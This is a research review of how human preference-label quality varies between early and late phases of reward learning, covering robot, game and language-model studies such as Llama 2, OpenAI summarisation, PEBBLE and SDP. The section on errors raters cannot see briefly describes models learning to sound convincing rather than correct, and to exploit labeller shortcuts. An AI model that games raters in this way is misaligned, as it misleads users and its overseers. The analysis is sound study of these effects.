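Only walking had both more ties and a lower match rate. In standing, where the gap was by far the largest, people declared fewer ties, agreed with one another more and matched the synthetic labels slightly better. The evidence on ties is uncertain for walking and running because two passages in the article describe the same charts differently. One describes ties as rising after step 110,000, while the other describes a temporary rise followed by a steady fall up to the last round. Metcalf and colleagues add that ties and clear preferences were about equally common in these two tasks at the end.

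Both interpretations could be true of different pairs. The clips came from stored behaviour, so a late round could mix easy pairs, which match an old clip with a new one, and hard pairs of two new clips. By the eighth round, walking and running had about as many pairs with low agreement as with high agreement, as such a mixture would produce. Labelling could then become easier on average while the pairs that matter most for a skilled agent remain hard to label.

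The amount of old behaviour in the late rounds depends on how long the program kept it. According to Hu and colleagues, the standard code for this kind of experiment draws questions from a store that holds 100 runs and discards the oldest first. A run of the walker lasts 1,000 steps, so the store would hold the last 100,000 steps. If Metcalf and colleagues used this setting, the unstructured behaviour from the first 10,000 steps would have left the store by step 110,000, and the last round would have included only behaviour from step 90,000 onwards.

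According to one of the two passages, ties in walking and running also began to rise again at about that time. This may be a coincidence, but it would be expected if the easiest comparisons had just disappeared. Even a store of this size can produce mixed pairs. When Hu and colleagues used one with the same walker, the current policy was still unlikely to produce the clips in the questions. Metcalf and colleagues could check the explanation by comparing agreement on pairs of recent clips with agreement on pairs that include an old one.

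A mixture of old and new clips doesn't explain the result for standing. The match rate there was the lowest of the three tasks over the whole of training, so the crowd's standard for good standing may have differed from the reward function's throughout. That difference would matter little while the figure kept falling over, because anyone can see that standing up is better. It would matter more once the figure was upright and could improve only in ways that people did not notice or value. The late gap could therefore have appeared without people becoming worse at labelling.

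### What a majority of 50 hides

Most developers cannot ask 50 people about every pair, and a majority vote can be much more accurate than any single voter. The table below shows how accuracy changes if each person errs independently and must pick one of the two clips. It assumes 51 voters to avoid ties.

| Chance that one person is right | Chance that the majority is right |
|---|---|
| 40% | 7% |
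| 55% | 76% |
| 60% | 93% |
| 70% | More than 99% |

In the first round, when agreement was low, the majority label could have been fairly accurate even if individual labellers did little better than guessing. The early advantage of human labels was observed in a crowd's majority labels, and a single trainer watching the same behaviour might have done worse than the synthetic labeller.

Majority voting makes labels less accurate when most people share the same mistake. If a misleading clip gives each person only a 40 per cent chance of being right, the majority of a large group will almost always be wrong. Shared mistakes would also raise agreement, which could explain why agreement rose while the labels became less useful than synthetic ones.

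*Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* had earlier found that agents trained on human labels did worse than agents trained on synthetic ones, and attributed part of the difference to random mistakes. A majority vote of 50 should remove most random mistakes, yet the agents in the crowd study still fell behind late in training. This gap is therefore more likely to come from something that many labellers had in common, or from the clips they were shown.

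There may also be better ways to combine votes than a simple majority. *Crowd-PrefRL* (2024) describes a method that combines votes using an estimate of each person's reliability. In most cases, agents trained on the resulting labels did better than agents trained on majority votes, especially when some people made many more errors than others. The method could also detect groups of people with a minority view, whose votes a majority label would leave out.

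The reward model that Metcalf and colleagues used may also have hidden some errors. It learned to predict both how the figure moves and which clip people prefer. The group introduced this technique in *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards* (2024) and reported that it helps most when feedback is scarce or noisy. With an ordinary reward model, poor labels might have done more damage in any phase.

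### Training only on pairs that people agree about

Metcalf and colleagues used the first round to test whether leaving out the pairs that divided the crowd would improve a reward model, as it could if low agreement meant bad labels. They trained one set of agents on the 100 pairs with the highest agreement and another on the 100 with the lowest, and compared both with agents trained on 100 random pairs. The table shows the normalised returns, along with the results for synthetic labels from the earlier comparison.

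| Task | Highest agreement | Random | Lowest agreement | Synthetic labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stand | 0.55 | 0.66 | 0.44 | 0.54 |
| Walk | 0.56 | 0.87 | 0.49 | 0.69 |
| Run | 1.08 | 1.01 | 0.87 | 0.96 |

The pairs with the highest agreement were less useful than random pairs in standing and walking. They were more useful in running, but by less than a standard deviation. The pairs with the lowest agreement were the least useful in every task.

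In standing and walking, choosing the pairs with the highest agreement removed the crowd's advantage over the synthetic labeller. This filter discards ties and weak preferences, so those labels may have carried useful information. But the results for the lowest-agreement pairs show that the agents also needed some clear examples of better and worse behaviour.

This was a limited test of filtering. Only about 30 of the 200 pairs had even moderate agreement (a kappa of around 0.5), so people had also disagreed about most of the "highest agreement" pairs. Metcalf and colleagues discarded the 27 pairs that people could not judge, which left 173, so the highest and lowest sets had to share at least 27 pairs. The test also covered only the first round, so it doesn't show whether filtering would have helped near the end, when agreement was higher and the labels may have had different faults.

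Gooding and Mansoor (2023), in *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found something similar with summaries of online posts. They built four training sets of 2,000 pairs each from existing human comparisons: one with the highest agreement, one with the lowest, one with a balanced range, and one chosen at random. They trained a reward model on each set and tested how well it predicted human choices on 1,267 other pairs. The model trained on the balanced range was the most accurate, and the one trained on the lowest agreement was clearly the worst.

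Filtering pairs by agreement can also make a reward model better at judging one kind of quality and worse at judging another. Gooding and Mansoor compared the models' scores with expert ratings of news summaries, using a rank correlation that is 1 when two rankings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated. For coherence, the correlation was 0.54 for the model trained on the balanced range and 0.35 for the one trained on the highest agreement. For factual consistency with the source, it was 0.35 for the balanced-range model and 0.75 for the highest-agreement model.

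Gooding and Mansoor argue that people tend to agree when one summary is much better than the other, and that a reward model learns only superficial lessons from such pairs. Their pairs did not come from successive phases of training, so the study provides no direct evidence about early and late labels. But if the argument also holds for behaviour, rising agreement during training could mean that the questions have become less informative.

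### Other studies of successive policies

Nobody appears to have repeated the ten-round study with a new crowd. The closest recent work is Ji and Chen's analysis of live ratings, which found that one person's ratings were inconsistent over time. The crowd study could not measure this kind of inconsistency.

A study of robot hands is closer in design to the crowd study, because people labelled the behaviour of successive policies. Ding, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Learning a Universal Human Prior for Dexterous Manipulation from Human Preference*, trained simulated hands for tasks such as handing over an object or opening a bottle. Five people watched pairs of videos and chose the one in which the hands moved more like human hands, or answered "not sure". They gave 1,000 answers in each of four rounds, and the researchers used the answers to adjust the policies between rounds.

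Before the first round, the policies had trained for 20,000 runs on a hand-written reward function, and Ding and colleagues used only versions that could complete the task. Their study therefore shows what happens when people compare policies that are already competent, not policies still in early exploration.

After the first and last rounds, the same five people compared the adjusted policies with the original ones in 500 trials.

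| Policies compared with the originals | Prefer adjusted | Prefer original | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the first round | 25.1% | 22.2% | 52.7% |
| After the last round | 35.7% | 13.4% | 50.9% |

When people made a choice, the share who favoured the adjusted policy rose from 53 to 73 per cent. But they were still unsure in about half the trials, and the small fall in that proportion could easily be due to chance. The researchers had asked them to choose only if they saw a significant difference, which would have kept the number of unsure responses high.

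In the last comparison, people judged new behaviour against old, as they may often have done in the late rounds of the crowd study. But the robot hands' old behaviour was already competent, while the walker's may have included falls. Mixing old and new clips may therefore make labelling easier only if the old behaviour was visibly bad.

The overall figures hide large differences between tasks. The share of "not sure" answers fell from 57 to 26 per cent for the pen task but rose from 52 to 71 per cent for one of the catching tasks. Each comparison had only about 30 trials per task, so some of this variation is noise. Ding and colleagues do not report agreement between labellers for each round, so their results are no evidence for or against the rise in kappa.

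Their results do show that labels can be useful for one purpose and harmful for another. As the hands came to move more like human hands, their average success rate on the training tasks fell from 55 to 47 per cent. The labels would seem to have made the policies worse if judged only by the hand-written measure of success, although the policies had moved closer to what the labellers were asked to look for.

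## Records from the training of language models

The crowd study collected about 280,000 judgements of a simulated walker. Chatbot developers have collected even more comparisons, often in repeated rounds. They start with a model that has learned to predict text and train it on example answers. They then alternate between having people compare pairs of the latest version's answers and using the comparisons to train it further. The labels from successive rounds therefore record how people judged a series of improving policies.

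This evidence is observational, because the developers were trying to improve a product and changed the raters, the questions and the instructions whenever that seemed useful. The records also leave out early exploration, so "early" here means the first rounds of feedback on a policy that was already fairly competent.

### Fourteen weeks of comparisons

*Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) reports that Meta collected 1,418,091 comparisons in 14 weekly batches while training a family of chat models. An annotator wrote a prompt, read two answers and had to choose one, then rated the chosen answer as significantly better, better, slightly better, or "negligibly better / unsure".

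Meta took the two answers from different variants of the model and varied the temperature, which controls how random the choice of words is. Both steps should have made the answers easier to tell apart than two samples from one model at one setting.

Over the 14 weeks, the share of pairs in the weakest preference category grew and the share of strong preferences shrank. Touvron and colleagues chart these shares and call the growth dramatic, but their text gives no percentages. They attribute the change to better models, which left annotators choosing between "two equally high-quality responses". The Bradley-Terry model also predicts weaker preferences when both answers come from a policy that is already good.

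In the crowd study, by contrast, agreement rose during training. One possible reason is that the crowd judged clips from a store of past behaviour, while Meta collected each new set of comparisons on its latest models. Meta's annotators would therefore rarely have compared a visibly bad old answer with a good new one.

Annotators report how strong their preferences are, but these ratings do not show whether they chose correctly. The ratings do correlate with other measures of quality. Touvron and colleagues say that annotators agreed with one another more often when the two answers were more distinct. They also tested how often their reward models predicted the annotators' choices on pairs of answers not used in training.

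| Strength of preference | Correct predictions, safety | Correct predictions, helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 94.3% | 80.7% |
| Better | 76.3% | 67.5% |
| Slightly better | 65.7% | 60.9% |
| Negligibly better or unsure | 55.3% | 54.7% |

In the bottom row, the reward models predict the annotators' choices little better than chance. Either the annotators chose almost at random, or they had reasons that the reward models could not detect.

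A change in the mix of pairs can therefore make labels less predictable even if nothing else changes. Suppose the four preference strengths, from strongest to weakest, make up 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent of an early batch, and 10, 20, 30 and 40 per cent of a late one. With the helpfulness figures above, the share of correct predictions would fall from 70 to 62 per cent. These mixes are invented, but they show that even a large shift towards weak preferences might lower that share by only a few points.

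Meta also used the strength of each preference in training. When the annotator has to pick a winner, the loss given earlier reduces to

−log σ(r₁ − r₂)

where r₁ is the reward model's score for the chosen answer, r₂ is its score for the rejected one, and σ is the logistic function from the Bradley-Terry formula. Touvron and colleagues subtracted a margin, m, inside the brackets. In one version, m was 3 for "significantly better", 2 for "better", 1 for "slightly better" and 0 for the weakest category.

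Suppose the chosen answer already scores 2 points more than the rejected one. Without a margin, the push to widen the gap is 1 − σ(2), or 0.12. With a margin of 3, it is 1 − σ(−1), or 0.73, so training keeps driving the scores apart. The margin raised accuracy on the strongest helpfulness preferences from 79.1 to 80.7 per cent, while accuracy on the weakest barely changed, from 54.5 to 54.3 per cent. The margin helped less as weak preferences became more common.

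The batches also grew, from 5,561 comparisons in the first week to 249,356 in the last. The first seven batches contain 20 per cent of all the comparisons, and the last three contain 45 per cent. Most of the labels therefore come from the later weeks, when annotators more often judged the answers to be similar in quality.

### What else changed during those weeks

Better models are a plausible explanation for the weaker preferences, but Meta changed several other things over the same period.

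| | First batch | Last batch |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens per example, including earlier conversation | 547 | 1,008 |
| Tokens per answer | 159 | 259 |
| Turns per conversation | 4.4 | 4.3 |

Touvron and colleagues say they deliberately collected more conversations with several turns, but the average number of turns hardly changed. The texts themselves got longer, so an annotator in the last week had almost twice as much to read, and might have chosen "unsure" because comparing two long answers closely takes more time and patience.

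The prompts also became harder, because Meta told annotators to begin with fairly simple ones and move on to more complex ones. This could have made the answers easier or harder to compare. One variant of the model might answer a hard prompt well while the other failed, which would give a clear preference. But the annotator might not know the subject well enough to judge the answers.

Meta hired more annotators as the work went on, while its existing annotators gained experience. New annotators may be less sure of themselves. Experienced annotators work faster and may notice faults in both answers that they would once have missed.

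The weakest category counts "negligibly better" and "unsure" responses together, which makes these explanations harder to separate. "Negligibly better" is a judgement about the answers, while "unsure" may describe the annotator's own knowledge. The models had probably become more alike in quality if most of the growth was in "negligibly better" responses, but if it was in "unsure" responses, the labels had become less reliable for a different reason.

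Meta could have tested for changes in the annotators by including the same set of earlier response pairs in every batch. OpenAI had done something similar three years earlier.

### Agreement about summaries

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, trained language models to summarise Reddit posts. They worried that labellers' standards would drift as new people joined and others gained experience, so in most batches they included pairs comparing the summary written by the post's author with one from a baseline model trained only on examples. Labellers preferred each kind at a roughly constant rate. A general change in standards is therefore unlikely, though changes in individual labellers' standards could have cancelled out in the average.

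The researchers also labelled some pairs themselves and measured how often they agreed with one another. For two-way choices, guessing gives 50 per cent.

| Pairs the researchers compared | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Two summaries from one policy trained on human feedback | About 65% |
| Two summaries from the baseline model | 73%, give or take 4 |
| A baseline summary and a human-written one | About 80% |
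| Pairs the researchers had discussed | About 95% |

The first two rows come closest to a comparison between phases, because each pair comes from a single policy, either before or after training on feedback. Agreement was about 8 points lower after training, as one would expect if the trained policy made fewer obvious mistakes. The evidence is weak, however, because the 73 per cent figure has a wide margin of error and the lower figure is for summaries sampled at a high temperature, which may not be true of the baseline pairs.

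Agreement before any discussion was highest when the two summaries came from different sources. Such pairs are easier to judge than pairs from one policy, and an old robot clip paired with a new one should likewise be easier to judge than two clips from the same policy.

If two people make mistakes independently and are equally accurate on every pair, 65 per cent agreement means that each is right about 77 per cent of the time, and 80 per cent agreement means about 89 per cent. Researchers who share a bias, such as a preference for longer summaries, could agree as often but be less accurate.

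The 95 per cent figure suggests that much of the disagreement arose because one person had overlooked something, which a conversation could correct. But people who discuss a pair no longer judge it independently, and some may have deferred to a more confident colleague, so the figure is not an estimate of accuracy.

The labellers hired by Stiennon and colleagues agreed with one another on 72 per cent of pairs in the training data. Taking the majority of three labels raised the labellers' agreement with the researchers from 72 to 77 per cent, but the researchers usually collected only one label per pair so that they could cover more pairs.

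Those averages provide little information about late training, because only about 13 per cent of the pairs in the final reward model's data compared two summaries from the same policy trained by reinforcement learning. Many of the other pairs included summaries from earlier models or humans, which makes the two summaries easier to tell apart. Meta's data, by contrast, was weighted towards its later models.

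### Why two answers from one model are hard to rank

An earlier OpenAI project had the same difficulty. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) asked labellers to choose the best of four texts, all sampled from one policy during training. The texts were summaries in one task and story continuations that should sound positive and happy in another.

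Two of the researchers each labelled 100 items per task, choosing among four texts generated by the original model. They picked the same text for 61 per cent of summaries and 62 per cent of stories, compared with 25 per cent expected from guessing. The summary figure is 0.48 of the way from chance to perfect agreement, almost the same as the 0.46 for the baseline pairs in the later project. The labellers agreed with one another less often, on 46 per cent of summaries and 38 per cent of stories.

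Ziegler and colleagues explain that questions about which text is better have no unambiguous right answer, especially when the texts are similar. Samples from one policy tend to share its strengths and faults, so they differ only slightly, or each is worse in a different way. For example, one summary may leave out the deadline in a post, while another gets the name of the writer's sister wrong. Two careful readers may notice both faults and still disagree about which is worse.

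Collecting more labels will not fully solve this, because averaging votes does not establish how to weigh an omission against a mistake. Ziegler and colleagues suggest asking people to describe what is wrong with a summary or to correct it. Two people who name different faults can still agree that both are real.

In an early version of their project, labellers scored each text from 1 to 10, and their scores tended to drift as they adjusted to the texts the changing policy produced.

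Checking the labellers became harder as training went on. Scale AI, which supplied them, mixed in test questions with known good answers and dropped people who did badly. The texts in the test questions came from the original model, so at first nobody could tell these questions from the real ones, but an observant labeller could once the policy had changed. If labellers then took more care over the test questions, as they might have, the test results would have overstated the quality of the late labels.

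### Whether people repeat a weak preference

If preferences become weaker as models improve, people may also become less likely to give the same answer twice. None of these training records measures this, but one small experiment gives some evidence of how self-consistency varies with preference strength.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports an experiment in which people compared two answers to questions they had previously asked ChatGPT. A current model wrote both answers, one with access to facts about the person and one without. People could rate either answer much better or slightly better, or rate the two about the same. Ten participants came back three days later and judged 75 of the pairs again without seeing their earlier choices.

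| First judgement | Preferred the same answer again | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Much better | 34 of 46 | 73.9% |
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 | 58.6% |
| All | 51 of 75 | 68.0% |

The difference is in the expected direction, but with so few pairs it could easily be due to chance. A simple test gives a p-value of about 0.17, even when the 75 judgements are treated as independent, though they came from only ten people.

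The low overall figure is more striking, because a program had already screened the pairs for substantial differences and the participants were judging answers to their own questions. They still changed or dropped about a quarter of their strong preferences within three days. Some may have had good reasons, since a person's needs can change, or an answer may seem less impressive on a second reading.

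Every pair compared an answer that used personal facts with one that did not, so the study offers no direct evidence about phases of training. If the same rates applied across phases, a drop in the share of strong preferences from 70 to 30 per cent would lower self-consistency only from 69 to 63 per cent. A developer would need far more than 75 repeated judgements per phase to detect a change of that size.

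Because of the inconsistency, the researchers tested their reward model only on pairs with strong preferences. This is a reasonable way to get cleaner data, but it does not remove mistakes that people make confidently.

### Errors that raters cannot see

Raters tend to hesitate, disagree and contradict themselves when two answers are equally good, but they may do none of these things when they overlook a mistake. Suppose someone asks a chatbot how long cooked rice keeps in the fridge. One answer gives the right figure in a single plain sentence. The other is longer and more formal, cites three sources, and gives a figure that is several days too high.

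If nine in ten raters prefer the worse of two answers because they miss its errors, two raters will still agree 82 per cent of the time. They may also rate it "significantly better" and choose it again a week later. The pair looks easy by every measure except label accuracy. The Llama 2 record would count it as a strong preference, so the growing share of weak preferences in that record cannot show whether hidden errors became more or less common.

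Mistakes that raters miss could make up a larger share of a model's errors as training goes on. When raters notice a mistake, they choose the other answer, and the next version of the model becomes less likely to repeat the mistake. Their choices don't discourage the mistakes they miss in this way. A model may even learn to sound more convincing, because raters reward convincing answers whether or not they are right.

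Raters rely on features that are quick to check. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) reports that people evaluating language models' answers leaned heavily on length, formality and the number of citations, and that fluent writing and citations can mask factual errors. In Meta's evaluations, Touvron and colleagues noticed that annotators preferred Llama 2-Chat for its style on some factual questions that both it and ChatGPT had answered correctly. Choosing by style does not harm accuracy when both answers are right, but it would if only one were right and the annotator could not tell which.

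Ziegler and colleagues found a related problem in their summaries. Their policies learned to copy whole sentences from the source, and labellers preferred the results to human-written summaries for 96 per cent of Reddit posts and 84 per cent of news articles. Copying made the summaries more truthful. The researchers counted 26 of 30 Reddit summaries and 29 of 30 news summaries that contained only supported statements, compared with 6 of 30 for the original model in each case. But they had also wanted the summaries to be good, and they suspected that some labellers were checking for copied text because it was fast.

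The agreement figures fit the suspicion that labellers shared a shortcut. On the Reddit summaries, labellers chose the same text as one another 46 per cent of the time but the same text as a researcher only 38 per cent of the time. A shared shortcut would produce such a gap because it makes labellers more alike without bringing them closer to what the researchers had in mind. However, the gap is small relative to the uncertainty, and those items came from the original model.

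To measure hidden errors, an experimenter needs answers already known to be right or wrong, and raters who do not know which are which. Similar raters, under the same time limit, would then judge answers from an early and a late version of one model. Wen and colleagues reported in 2024 that human evaluators made more mistakes about a model's answers after it was trained on human feedback than before. There are few newer measurements of how raters' accuracy changes as answers improve. *Plausibility as Failure* describes how people judge, but does not compare successive versions of a model.

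### What developers do with hard comparisons

Developers could avoid many hard comparisons by collecting all their labels on an early model, but those labels may be less useful. Ziegler and colleagues trained one set of policies only on labels for the original model's texts, and another on the same number of labels collected as the policy changed. People preferred the second set's summaries about two thirds of the time. They showed no clear preference between the two sets' story continuations, perhaps because labellers were judging these by a simpler standard that the reward model could learn from a few thousand examples.

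The researchers warn that results varied considerably between training runs, so some of the advantage for summaries may be noise. However, Touvron and colleagues at Meta gave the same reason for collecting new comparisons each week: a reward model can quickly lose accuracy on a new version's answers if it has seen only older ones. A late label may be more useful than an early one for training the current policy, even if it is less reliable.

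For Llama 3, released in 2024, Meta changed how it handled weak preferences. It renamed the weakest category "marginally better", dropping the word "unsure". Annotators could also improve the answer they chose by editing it or telling the model what to fix, so some prompts had three ranked answers, with the edited one on top. Editing can create a clear difference where the model's two answers are nearly tied, provided the annotator can see what needs fixing.

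For training, Meta then used only the pairs that annotators had rated "significantly better" or "better". Suppose, as an invented example, that 60 of 100 pairs are close calls, on which raters are right 55 per cent of the time. The other 40 look clear, but in four of them the preferred answer contains a hidden error that makes it the worse one. In total, 31 of the 100 labels are wrong. If the developer drops the close calls, only four of the remaining 40 labels are wrong, so accuracy rises from 69 to 90 per cent. But those four are all on pairs that looked clear to raters, and the share of labels with a hidden error rises from 4 to 10 per cent.

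Developers can also discard too many labels. Stiennon and colleagues gained nothing by leaving out low-confidence labels or those from the workers who agreed least with the researchers. Gooding and Mansoor, who used the same collection of summaries, report that 22 people split evenly over two summaries of a post about a road trip, while all 22 chose the same summary of a post about dating a married man. Their reward models learned best from comparisons that varied in how much people agreed. Losing some useful comparisons does less harm when a developer has more of them. Meta had over a million for Llama 2, compared with about 65,000 in the summary project.

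Llama 2 and the summary models are several generations old, but *Preference Data*, Lambert's textbook chapter on practice as of 2026, describes developers still buying human comparisons in weekly batches and trying to collect them on answers from the current family of models. A typical contract might last six weeks. Part of the first weeks is spent settling the instructions and calibrating the work, and Lambert expects developers to discard a larger share of the early batches because of quality problems. Early labels can therefore be worse than late ones for reasons unrelated to the model, even as the comparisons get harder.

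People also make a smaller share of the comparisons, as developers use language models for more of them. In subjects such as mathematics, a program can often check which answer is correct, so a rater does not need to spot the error. Much of the human effort has moved to writing prompts and to tasks at the limit of what models can do. Lambert says that the balance between human and AI labels in the latest models is unknown, and that no openly released model comes with both its full human preference data and an account of how the developers collected it. Outsiders therefore cannot check whether preferences still weaken from one batch to the next, as they did for Llama 2.

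## Experiments that change what people are asked to judge

Records from language-model training cannot show why label quality differs between phases, because the developers changed many things at once. Some training methods for robots and games provide a better test because they change what the labeller sees. If early feedback is poor because random behaviour gives people nothing to judge, better behaviour at the start should help. Late feedback may be poor because the remaining differences are small, in which case choosing or presenting the comparisons more carefully should help.

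A method that changes what people are asked to judge could work by making the labels more accurate, by producing more of them, or by asking about more informative behaviour. Most tests use a synthetic labeller that never makes a mistake, so better behaviour cannot make its labels more accurate, and any gain must have another cause. Tests with people could reveal a change in accuracy, but they are less common. In *Leveraging Sub-optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, Muslimani and Taylor (2024) surveyed 45 studies of preference learning and found that fewer than half had tested their method on anyone other than their own authors.

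### Exploring before the first question

*PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) tested a period of exploration before the agent's first question, which the agents in the B-Pref tests also went through. In the PEBBLE method, this period lasts 10,000 steps.

During this period, the agent earns a reward for reaching unfamiliar states. At each step, the program measures the distance from the current state to its k-th nearest neighbour among the stored states, where k is a fixed number. The reward is the logarithm of that distance, rescaled. If the cup-carrying robot is still beside the sink, the distance might be 2 centimetres, which gives a reward of about 0.7 before rescaling. In a part of the kitchen where it has rarely been, the distance might be 100 centimetres, which gives 4.6. The robot therefore learns to travel around the kitchen, although this reward has nothing to do with carrying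 water.

Lee and colleagues tested this on a four-legged walking task with 1,400 synthetic labels. Agents learned faster and ended up walking better if they had explored first. Adding the exploration period to an older learning method also improved its results on this task and on a two-legged one. The researchers attribute the gain to the greater variety of behaviour that the teacher could compare. More accurate labels could not explain it, because the synthetic labels were all correct.

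But exploration also changes the agent: by the time the questions begin, it has practised moving its legs and has varied experience to learn from. To separate this effect from that of better questions, a researcher could collect labels on the explorer's clips and use the resulting reward model to train a new agent from scratch. If the new agent also learned faster than usual, the questions must have been better.

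### Starting from demonstrations

*Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* describes another way to avoid random behaviour. The agent first learns to imitate recordings of a person playing the game, then produces the first clips for people to label.

In most of the experiments, a synthetic labeller gave up to 6,800 labels, 500 of them before the main training began. Demonstrations helped greatly in four of the nine games. In two of these, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, agents trained on preferences alone made no progress. In Q\*bert, an agent with demonstrations and 1,100 labels did better than one with 6,800 labels and no demonstrations. A fifth of the demonstrations, typically a single game, was enough for a significant improvement.

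Label accuracy cannot explain these gains either, since the labels were synthetic. Better questions may explain part of them, but the demonstrations also trained the agent directly. They stayed in the agent's store throughout training, and part of the training objective kept pushing the agent towards the expert's actions, so some of the gain would have occurred even if the questions had been no better. In Enduro, a driving game in which the expert played relatively poorly, the demonstrations made the agent worse.

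The researchers also used the demonstrations to produce labels without asking anyone. They paired each clip from the imitator's first games with a clip from the expert and labeled the expert's clip as better. With 500 initial questions, this added 1,000 labels. In Private Eye, training on preferences seriously reduced the performance of an agent that had learned by imitation, unless it also had these automatic labels.

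### Labelling poor behaviour automatically

Muslimani and Taylor use the same idea in reverse with a method called Sub-optimal Data Pre-training, or SDP, which assumes that random behaviour is bad and labels it accordingly. It works in four steps:

1. A random policy produces 50,000 steps of behaviour, and the program gives every step the lowest possible reward.
2. The reward model trains on these labels, so it starts out predicting low rewards for such behaviour.
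3. The agent trains on the same data and briefly acts in the environment, which changes how it behaves.
4. People or a synthetic labeller begin answering questions, but only about the new behaviour.

Some of the automatic labels will be wrong. If the cup-carrying robot reached the table by luck, SDP would still give that run the lowest reward. Such cases are rare when the policy is random, and Muslimani and Taylor found that the resulting error was small.

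Adding SDP to four existing methods, each tested on nine simulated robot tasks with synthetic preferences, significantly improved either the final policy or the speed of learning in 23 of the 36 combinations. It made no significant difference in the other 13. PEBBLE was one of the four methods, so SDP can help even when the agent has already explored.

In a further test, the labeller gave numerical scores to single clips. Agents learned two-legged walking less well when the researchers left out either the reward model's training or the agent's extra training. The method therefore depends on both the automatic labels and the change in the agent's behaviour. A rule produces these labels, so the reward model gets far more data without more human effort.

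### Tests of the early phase with people

The PEBBLE team also trained agents with their own preferences, teaching a one-legged robot to do a backflip with 50 comparisons. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, had used 900 comparisons, also their own, to teach the same kind of robot to do repeated backflips. The difference does not isolate the effect of exploration, because PEBBLE also makes better use of old experience by recalculating the reward for every stored step whenever the reward model changes.

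In the Atari study, contractors with no experience of reinforcement learning labelled clips only for agents that had demonstrations. The study therefore shows that people can label such clips, but not whether demonstrations made their labels more accurate.

Muslimani and Taylor directly compared PEBBLE with and without SDP, using preferences from 16 people, 12 of whom had some expertise in AI or machine learning. Seven people taught agents to swing a pendulum upright, and 12 taught agents to swing up and balance a pole on a cart, so some did both. In each task, a participant taught one agent with SDP and one without. Each agent received 40 preferences in the pendulum task or 48 in the pole task.

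In both tasks, SDP significantly improved either the final policy or the speed of learning. The agents received the same number of human labels, so the gain came from something other than more human feedback, possibly the automatic labels, more informative clips or more accurate answers. SDP also helped with a synthetic labeller, so it can help without making people more accurate, though greater accuracy may have contributed. Comparing people's answers with each task's hand-written reward function would show whether SDP made those answers more accurate.

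These methods also affect how to interpret the first round of the crowd study, in which human labels were more useful than synthetic ones. The simulated walker had explored for 9,000 steps before anyone judged it. Human labels might have had a smaller advantage, or none, if people had judged only random movement.

### When to ask for labels

If late labels teach less than early ones, a researcher might want to collect most of them near the start. Christiano and colleagues used a schedule of this kind. In the simulated robot tasks, a quarter of the comparisons concerned a random policy. In the Atari games, 500 of the 5,500 did, and the rate of labelling after T million frames was then roughly proportional to

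5 / (T + 5)

The labeling rate halves after 5 million frames and falls to a tenth of its initial value after 45 million. Excluding the first 500 labels, half of those collected over 50 million frames arrive in the first 12 million frames.

Christiano and colleagues scheduled labels to produce a good reward model from the start, while leaving enough for later to adapt it as the agent reached new states. They did not compare this schedule with a constant rate. In the B-Pref tests, Lee and colleagues asked more of the questions earlier or later in training and found little difference in most tasks.

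The Atari system also trained its reward model on only the latest 3,000 labels, to give enough weight to new behaviour. By the end of a run with 5,500 labels, it had dropped the first 2,500, including all those on the random policy. Early labels can therefore help the agent get started even if the final reward model does not use them.

Christiano and colleagues compared reward models trained only on labels collected at the start with models that kept receiving labels throughout training. Agents with only early labels did poorly. In Pong, a table-tennis game, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, so it repeated the same long rally indefinitely.

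The labels in this comparison were synthetic and correct, but they covered only early behaviour, so the reward model was unreliable in situations the agent reached later. Accurate early labels are therefore not enough. Ziegler and colleagues found a similar advantage for continued labelling when people judged summaries, but not when they judged stories.

Researchers have studied timing in more detail for advice, where the teacher tells the agent what to do instead of judging what it has done. A teacher with a limited budget can give all its advice at the start, spread it over training, save it for states where the choice of action matters most, or step in only when the agent is about to make a mistake. *Quantifying the Effect of Feedback Frequency in Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (Harnack, Pivin-Bachler and Navarro-Guerrero, 2022) reviews earlier studies and reports that the last of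 these strategies consistently worked best.

Such a teacher stops giving feedback as the agent improves, so less feedback late in training can be a sign of efficient teaching. But the method may be hard for people, who would have to notice the mistake, undo it and suggest something better. A teaching program can do this easily.

Harnack and colleagues simulated robot arms that had to reach a target. A program checked whether the arm's last movement had taken its hand further from the target. If so, the agent undid the movement and tried another. The researchers varied the chance of a check from 0 to 99 per cent and trained 20 agents at each setting. The best frequency of checks changed as the agents became more skilled and also depended on the difficulty of the task.

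A program judged every movement, so the results show how useful different amounts of feedback are, but not whether people give better feedback early or late.

### Comparisons that people find hard to make

The simplest remedy late in training is to let people decline a comparison. Christiano and colleagues told their contractors to answer "tie" if two clips looked about the same and "can't tell" if they could not understand or evaluate them. They trained the reward model on the ties and discarded the "can't tell" pairs. Meta's weakest preference rating for Llama 2 combined these two answers.

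The contractors also had written rules for close cases. When comparing two Ants, which are simulated four-legged robots, they were to prefer the one standing upright or, failing that, the one whose centre was higher. If both robots were upright or neither was, they were to prefer the one moving faster to the right. Such a rule can help people compare height and movement early in training, when every robot has fallen over, and speed late in training, when every robot is upright.

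On this task, human labels were clearly more useful than synthetic ones. Christiano and colleagues think this was because people were told to prefer an upright robot, although only one agent was trained on human labels. The hand-written reward function also rewarded staying upright, but less helpfully. The human labels may therefore have been more useful even where they disagreed with the synthetic ones, though those disagreements would have counted as labeling errors.

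Clip length also matters. Christiano and colleagues found that people needed some time to understand what was happening in very short clips, and that longer clips made each comparison more useful for training the reward model. They chose clips of one to two seconds. In Q\*bert, the agent trained on human labels never got past the first level, and they suggested that the short clips may have been confusing. A longer clip of the cup-carrying robot could help late in training if it showed both the fast turn and the puddle behind the counter.

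Many systems instead try to choose better pairs. PEBBLE usually picks pairs where the reward model's prediction is closest to 50/50. With a synthetic labeller, this rule and one based on disagreement between reward models both beat random selection on the four-legged walking task, but neither helped on two simpler tasks. Christiano and colleagues found that selecting by disagreement made results worse in some tasks. In the Atari study with demonstrations, selecting by disagreement was no better than random selection.

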